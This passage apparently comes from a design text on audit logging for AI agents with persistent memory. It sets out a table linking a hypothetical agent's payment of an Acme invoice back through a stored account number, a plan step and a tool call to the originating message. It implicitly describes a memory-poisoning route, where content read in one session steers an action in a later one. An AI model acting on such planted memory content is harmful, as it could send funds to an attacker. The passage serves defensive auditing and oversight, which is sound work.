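The log must also connect an action to content that another agent or an earlier session read. Each call to a specialist needs the identifier of the call that caused it, and each stored item needs the identifiers of its sources. If SPA had paid the Acme invoice, an auditor should be able to trace the payment through these records:

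| Record | Link to the previous step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday's payment | The plan that requested it and the stored item that supplied the account number |
| The stored item | Its label and the step in Monday's plan that created it |
| Monday's step | The tool call that fetched the invoice |
| The tool call | The message that contained the invoice, with its sender and a hash of its contents |

With these links, the auditor does not need NeuroTaint's method of inferring the memory's influence from similar wording. When an agent merges two memories, the new item needs links to the sources of both. The operator must also keep the source records for at least as long as the stored item. If Monday's log expires after six months and the agent uses the account number again a year later, the auditor can find the stored item but not the message it came from.
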